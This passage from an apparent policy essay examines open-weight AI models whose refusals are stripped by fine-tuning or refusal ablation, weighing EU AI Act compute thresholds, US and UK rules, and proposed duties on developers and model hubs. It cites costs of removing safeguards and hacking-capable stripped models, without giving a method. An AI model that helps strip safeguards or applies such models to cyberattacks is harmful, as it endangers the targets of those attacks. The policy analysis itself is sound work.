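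The second benefit was time for defenders to repair flaws, and this one lasts after publication because a repaired flaw stays repaired even if someone removes the model's refusals. Z.ai claimed in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But two weeks is a short time to find flaws, write repairs and get people to install them. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview about five months before reporting that an open model had come close to matching Mythos. Fasano and colleagues write that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

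*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organizations register before using their most capable hacking models. A developer can keep that requirement for as long as it hosts the model. Z.ai's restriction ended when the company published the weights, and Z.ai can't reimpose it. The model card later listed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 quantized versions.

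### When does EU law treat a modifier as the provider?

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for a general-purpose model on the provider, the company or person that develops it and puts it on the market. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission explained that this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. As an indicator, the Commission uses computing power. A modifier normally counts as a provider if

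*C*′ > *C* / 3

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the original and *C*′ is the number used to train the modification.

A common rule of thumb makes it possible to put numbers on this. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND* for a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needed about

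6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose the hobbyist fine-tunes the model on 100 harmful examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them five times. That is 250,000 tokens, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. The threshold is 20 million times higher. To reach it, the hobbyist would have to train the model on five trillion tokens. Refusal ablation involves no training, so its *C*′ is arguably zero.

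A modifier often can't find out *C*, in which case the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it isn't. The $4,400 that Anthropic spent on its first attempt at stripping GLM-5.3 would rent a fast AI chip for about 2,200 hours at $2 an hour. If the chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it would perform about 3.2 × 10²¹ in that time, which is about a tenth of the lower threshold and a thousandth of the higher one, even if every operation counted as training. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which would buy about a fortieth of the lower threshold.

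Computing power is a reasonable proxy for new abilities, which usually take a lot of training, but a poor one for lost refusals. Because the Commission calls its criterion indicative, it could in principle decide that a modification using little computing power had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, but it doesn't seem to have done so. A modifier whose change counted as significant would mainly have to document the change and its training data, unless the model posed systemic risk, in which case they would have heavier duties to test it and reduce its risks.

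The original developer of a model with systemic risk has those heavier duties from the start. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, such developers should make their safeguards robust to attacks such as fine-tuning. This is probably the closest any official document comes to requiring tamper resistance. No open-weight model could meet this standard today if it were read literally, so its effect depends on how strictly the Commission interprets it.

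### The United States and elsewhere

In his executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told federal agencies to adopt a voluntary framework by August 1 for reviewing models before release. They must also develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". An open-weight model could presumably qualify, since the label depends on ability. But Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer, and the framework places no duty on anyone who later modifies a model.

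The government can test a foreign model even if the developer has not promised to delay release until the results are in. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service from July 16 and published the weights on July 27. The American and British AI institutes published a joint assessment on July 23, four days before the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of 41 test tasks, whereas the most capable proprietary models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. If the result had been alarming, the institutes could have warned people but could not have stopped publication. For GLM-5.3, CAISI's assessment appeared 20 days after the weights, too late to warn people before publication.

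There appears to be no federal law against removing a model's safeguards. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, but no rule against removing safeguards seems to have followed.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have given developers some responsibility for modified versions of their models. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model, and cheaply modified versions of it, from causing catastrophic harm. Someone else would have taken over those duties only by spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning and using a very large amount of computing power. Under the EU's threshold, by contrast, nobody has a provider's duties for a hobbyist's version. Critics argued that holding developers responsible for modified versions would discourage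 companies from publishing weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed a narrower rule that would make it a crime to possess or distribute an image generator made or adapted to produce sexual images of children. Such a law doesn't need a computing-power threshold or a definition of safeguards, because it applies to a tool with one plainly criminal purpose. An equivalent law for hacking would be hard to draft, because attackers and defenders can use the same model without safeguards.

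### Should developers and hosts have to do more?

Some counterterrorism researchers want developers of powerful open-weight models to try removing the models' refusals before release and to publish the results. If the refusals can be removed and the model has dangerous abilities, they think the developer should restrict or cancel the release. They also want duties for model hubs and for companies that run models for others, including checks on customers who make large-scale use of models with their refusals removed.

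The test would be cheap for any company able to train such a model, but its result is nearly certain, because researchers have so far undone the safeguards of every open-weight model they have seriously attacked. Requiring models to pass would therefore amount to a ban on publishing capable models. If developers only had to disclose the result, the rule would be easy to obey but uninformative. A more useful rule would require developers to measure what a model can do after its safeguards are removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because that result varies from model to model.

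Opponents of stricter rules have several reasons to value open weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power (Newsroom America, *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*, 2026). Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026) repeats Hugging Face's advice that companies keep an open model ready for their own defense. Vonk values a model on his own machine because nobody can take it away, raise its price or quietly change it. Protection from quiet changes matters for unauthorized modification because a firm that keeps a checked copy of the weights is safe from a host that swaps models or an employee who rewrites the instructions.

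The same *Anthropic Warns* article describes a public dispute between Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, who wants more American open models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favors caution. Each has a commercial interest in his position, since NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with strong hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and OpenAI also sells access to closed models. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who sell neither chips nor access to models.

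Much of the disagreement is about whether it matters that stripped models are easy to get. Determined criminals can strip a model themselves, and $1,200 is not much to a ransomware gang. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but told Stokel-Walker that criminals doing it themselves is different from a hub offering the results to everyone. He seems right about people with little skill or persistence. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, goes further and thinks the possible benefits of stripped models don't outweigh their risks, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). The developer of the stripping tool counters that most demand comes from legitimate research, but he has an obvious interest in thinking so, and the available counts of models and downloads can't confirm it.

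Cornelißen doubts that GLM-5.3 lowered the barrier for attackers as much as the headlines suggested. The most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, and a computer that can barely load a medium-quality version costs around €10,000. Anyone who can afford that, he argues, could have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. The comparison is weaker for someone planning a crime, because a company that hosts a model can screen requests and close accounts. Cornelißen acknowledges that a self-hosted model has no provider to block its user.

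The size of the largest models also strengthens the case for duties on hosting companies. A criminal who can't afford the hardware has to rent it or pay someone else to run the stripped model, and either way a company could notice. But checking would reduce customers' privacy, because a host would have to examine a private model's weights or test its answers to find out whether it is stripped. Many businesses choose open weights so that no outside company can see what they are doing. Checking only after a report of abuse would be less intrusive, but it would catch fewer stripped models.

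Rules for developers and rules for hubs would also cover different models. Chinese models account for about half of new stripped releases, and a duty on American developers would not cover them. A duty on Hugging Face would cover models from every country, though uploaders could move to another site.

Andrew Arditi, whose research made refusal ablation possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He said he would like a middle course between models that their developers control completely and models with nearly every restriction removed. Users could then customize a model without losing all its safeguards. Gated access for researchers and security testers would be another compromise, but it would favor people whose employer or university can vouch for them and leave out the novelist.

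A duty to disclose should be easier to agree on. A hub could require anyone who uploads a modified model to state what they changed. People who remove trained-in values for willing users already advertise it, so the rule would add almost no burden for them. Someone who wanted to deceive the accounting firm would ignore the rule, but the hub could then remove the model for its false description, without having to prove what its maker had designed it to do.
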